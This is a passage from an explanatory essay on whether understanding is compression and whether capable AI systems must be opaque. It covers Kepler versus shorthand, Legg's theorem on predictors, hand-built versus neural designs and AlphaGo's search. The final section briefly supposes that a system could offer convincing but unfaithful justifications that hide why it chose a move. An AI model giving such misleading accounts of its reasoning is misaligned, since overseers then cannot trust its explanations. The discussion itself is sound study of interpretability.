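| Kepler's laws and corrections | 2.3 | 23,000 bits, plus the laws and orbits | 5 |

The shorthand saves 496,000 bits, and Kepler's laws save at most another 121,000, about a quarter as many. The amount of compression is therefore a poor measure of how well someone understands the planets. The last column is a better measure, because the shorthand doesn't help anyone predict where the planet will be next.

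Queloz and Beckmann conclude that every compression exploits some structure, and that we should ask which structure it exploits. Shorthand exploits regularities in Brahe's writing, while Kepler's laws exploit regularities in planetary motion. Even a program that makes .zip files relies on crude predictions about which symbols will come next. Delétang and colleagues used an ordinary compressor to generate new data, although the results were noisy.

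Structure in a notation isn't always superficial, however. Queloz and Beckmann argue that reducing the logical connectives to the Sheffer stroke doesn't really simplify everyday reasoning, but is a real discovery about logic itself. So the same compression can count as understanding or not, depending on what someone wants to understand.

### Understanding as a social skill

One of the three theses Queloz and Beckmann defend is that people use the concept of understanding to identify robust competence, the ability to succeed in unfamiliar cases as well as routine ones. A record of past successes takes a long time to collect and can mislead, since a student may get a perfect exam score by memorising answers. Asking someone to explain a principle, or to say what would happen if something changed, is quicker and often more informative.

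Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are related. A new driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red, but a mechanic knows how the radiator, the coolant and the thermostat affect one another, and can therefore predict which repair will work. Such a model makes compression possible because people don't need to store what they can predict from it. Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding, not understanding itself.

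Their third thesis explains why human understanding takes such a compact form. Limited memory favours manageable models, but they argue this alone doesn't explain why people look for a few principles that a teacher can pass on in one sitting. They attribute this to social life, because experts have to demonstrate their understanding to earn trust, as when a doctor briefly explains a diagnosis, and teachers have to pass it on.

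They express the trade-off as a sum to minimise:

L(D|M) + λ · L(M),

where L(M) is the length of the model, L(D|M) is the length of what the model leaves unexplained, and λ is the weight given to simplicity. With λ = 1, this is minimum description length. Suppose a theory of 1,000 bits leaves 50,000 bits unexplained, and a theory of 30,000 bits leaves 10,000. The longer theory wins by 40,000 to 51,000 if λ is 1, but loses by 70,000 to 52,000 if λ is 2.

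A system trained only for accuracy doesn't have to demonstrate or teach anything. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, which is highly predictive but too complex for anyone to communicate. Their examples are neural networks and large climate models. They call Newton's understanding elegant because his laws were simple and predictive.

### Explaining the contrast or renaming it

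Queloz and Beckmann explain the contrast between Kepler and the stenographer by asking whether the compression helps to predict new positions, which Kepler's laws do and the shorthand does not. This test gives meaning to the phrase "the structure of the domain", which would be empty on its own.

That test can't distinguish Kepler's laws from a neural network that predicts the planets equally well, so by their definition the network can understand the planets too. Calling its understanding opaque only means that people can't follow it, and doesn't explain why they can't.

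A possible reason is the third thesis, that networks are free of the social pressures that shape human understanding. But Queloz and Beckmann report no experiment that separates these pressures from the effects of limited memory. They also don't say how to measure λ, so a compact theory could be attributed to strong social pressure and a sprawling one to weak pressure, however strong the pressure actually was. Law and medicine are hard to explain this way, because lawyers and doctors constantly have to teach and justify what they know, yet both subjects are still sprawling. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that some subjects are hard to compress, but then the subject matters at least as much as the social pressure.

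The comparison between people and networks is also uneven, because it sets laws that Kepler wrote down against weights, which are part of a network's inner workings. The human counterpart of the weights is the brain, and nobody can read Kepler's laws off a brain. A chatbot can state the three laws and teach them to a student. Social pressure may therefore affect what a system can put into words without making its inner workings any more readable. Queloz and Beckmann accept that some human understanding is hard to put into words, such as a chess grandmaster's sense of a good position.

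OpenAI's sparse networks show that training can make a network more readable, but the improvement came from limiting the number of connections, and the training did not involve teaching a student.

### The case that capable systems had to be opaque

Some people go further and argue that capable AI systems could not have been readable. They are responding to critics such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who blame the difficulty of understanding these systems on "giant inscrutable matrices", the large tables of weights inside a network. These critics would have preferred a more readable design. Such a system could still learn billions of facts by itself, such as that tyres are usually black, as long as people understood the format in which it stored them and the steps by which it used them.

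Defenders of neural networks point out that programmers spent decades writing specialised software for translation, speech and images, and that networks outperformed it within a few years. Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, also fell behind. Animal intelligence seems to have evolved the same way, since intelligent animals tend to have larger brains or more tightly packed neurons.

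This record is good evidence that networks are the easiest known way to build capable systems, but much weaker evidence that no readable alternative exists. Evolution never selected brains for readability, and it can miss good designs that are hard to reach in small steps. Animals evolved legs, for example, even though wheels are often more efficient for travel.

The defenders also argue that the difficulty comes from the subject matter. People write about so many real and imaginary things that any model that predicts their writing well would be hard to understand, whatever its design. This claim is an intuition, since nobody has built an equally capable model with a very different design for comparison. The high estimates of epiplexity for text suggest that such a model would at least need a long description.

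But experiments with small networks show that a network can be hard to understand even when its task is simple. ARC couldn't fully explain its 432-parameter network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers. OpenAI's sparse networks had much smaller circuits than ordinary networks that predicted the same kind of code equally well, so opacity also depends on a network's design.

Covering a broad subject doesn't have to make each fact hard to find. If programmers wrote a chatbot by hand, with a chess engine for chess, a rhyme checker for poems and a long list of facts, someone could change the entry "penguins live in Antarctica" to "penguins live in Canada", and penguins would start to appear in its poems about Canada. The program would be too long for anyone to read in full, but each fact would be easy to look up, as in a telephone directory. We don't know whether such a program could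 match a neural network.

Another argument is that inscrutability comes from the limits of our understanding, not from the matrices themselves. An astronomer in 1600 might have called Brahe's tables inscrutable and recommended a different approach, but Kepler found his laws in them. The analogy is not close, because the planets happened to follow short laws and a network's weights may not. Astronomers also couldn't choose how the planets moved, whereas engineers can choose a different design.

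### Labels that make a system look readable

Hand-built systems may be less readable than they look. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) gives the example of a diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, both of which wet the pavement and so make it slippery. The diagram seems clear because of its labels, but the computer's calculations don't depend on them. If random strings replaced the labels, a reader would have to work out what each part stood for, as with the neurons in a neural network.

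This argument rests on an example anyone can check, and it fits the finding that students did better when they recognised the concept behind a program called "p". A label can also be wrong, because nothing in the calculation guarantees that the part labelled "rain" responds to rain.

One reader objected that Wentworth's title goes too far, because five unlabelled numbers are easier to understand than 5,000, but conceded that a trillion would be about as hopeless to understand as a quadrillion. Small hand-built systems are readable partly because they are small, so their readability doesn't show that a system as capable as a language model could be readable.

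### Whether a successful explanation would refute the claim

Critics of neural networks reply that capable systems don't have to be opaque. Researchers who try to interpret a network assume that they can translate it into a clearer, more abstract program, and if they succeed completely, that program will be readable and have the same abilities. This is correct as far as it goes, but translating the network into a readable language isn't enough, because the program could still consist mostly of an obscure string of data.

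A readable program might also be practically impossible to find without training a network first. Many networks can be converted into exactly equivalent decision trees, but searching for such a tree directly might take billions of years. That estimate is a guess about particular search methods. A theorem supports the general point, but it assumes that one-way functions exist. Under that assumption, no efficient method can find every short description.

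The critics answer that training is a blind search that finishes in a limited number of steps, so people with a good theory of intelligence should need fewer steps. But training finds a set of weights, not a readable version of them. Chess programs offer some support for the critics, because programmers wrote fairly successful rules for judging positions before networks replaced those rules. This doesn't show how far such rules could have improved.

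A middle way is to train a network while pushing it towards a readable form. A contributor to the discussion of *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, an online essay, argues that a gentle push has almost no effect and a strong one severely impairs the system. The contributor estimates that useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. That is an enormous loss of efficiency, but it doesn't make a readable network impossible.

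### A theorem about powerful predictors

The argument for inevitable opacity that comes closest to a proof uses a theorem from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). The theorem concerns programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proves that a predictor that can learn every sequence with Kolmogorov complexity up to n bits must itself have complexity of at least about n bits.

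The proof takes any predictor p and builds a sequence in which every symbol is the opposite of what p predicts. A program for this sequence needs only p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. Since p gets every symbol wrong, it can't learn the sequence. If p can learn every sequence with complexity up to n bits, this sequence's complexity must be more than n bits, so p's complexity must be at least roughly n bits.

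The theorem is about length, so it supports only the weak claim. Even that support is limited, because a predictor must be long only if it has to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. Legg points out that a predictor that always outputs "0" can learn a sequence with an arbitrarily complex beginning, provided that the rest is all zeros.

Legg also shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. The predictor tries all programs of up to n bits, which would take far too long in practice. The theorem therefore requires long predictors only because of sequences that are infeasible to compute. When time is limited, Legg's proof still implies that a predictor that can learn every sequence generated by programs up to a given length and running time must be about that long or take at least about that much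 time. But a language model only has to predict human writing, not every sequence of a certain complexity.

*Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) combines the theorem with the observation that fairly simple training code produces extremely complicated language models. Wyeth expects any short algorithm for intelligence to become complicated in the same way until its contents look like noise, because a perfectly compressed file has no visible patterns. Wyeth calls the essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification".

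Compressed data looks like noise only when the compression is nearly perfect. In the memorisation experiments, the networks' weights took up several times more space than the information they stored. Ordinary English text takes up about eight times as many bits as it would if perfectly compressed, and it is still readable. A system that can be several times longer than the minimum therefore doesn't have to look like noise.

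### Opaque knowledge with readable values

Some people in this debate accept that a system's knowledge of the world will be opaque, but hope that its values can be readable. They imagine a system with two parts, one that predicts what will happen and another that specifies which outcomes to pursue. The values could be short even though the knowledge would have to be enormous. This design proposal is based on intuition, and ordinary language models aren't divided this way.

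AlphaZero's goal is to win under the rules of chess, which anyone can read. Knowing this goal helps people predict that it will usually win, but not which move it will play. Outside games, even a short goal may be hard to check. People can read the goal "keep people healthy", but its effect depends on how the system represents people and health, and those representations are in the part of the system that people can't read.

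### AlphaGo's search and its network

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, was partly readable. It searched through possible sequences of moves and used a neural network to estimate how promising each position was. A Go player can follow a sequence move by move, but the network's estimate is a number that depends on training with a great many games.

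The search is far too large for anyone to read in full, but it is still easy to inspect. A player who wonders what would happen after a different move can look at that line alone. The network is more opaque, because splitting its calculation into separate multiplications gives the player nothing comparable.

Human experts also combine steps they can describe with judgements they can't. If others insist on reasons, an expert may come up with an argument that had little to do with the decision. AlphaGo could similarly display a few continuations that happened to agree with its network. These might convince a player without revealing why the network preferred the move, so the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. This is a problem for Queloz and Beckmann's view, since pressure to demonstrate understanding could lead experts to produce better justifications instead of simpler models.

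Insisting on reasons could also make decisions worse. A Go master who played only the moves that were easiest to justify would probably play less well, and so would AlphaGo if it spent more of its computing time on search and less on the network. Both claims are intuitions rather than measured results. Experts could instead say what experience a judgement is based on and how often similar judgements have been right. Others could then decide how far to trust it without knowing the reasons.
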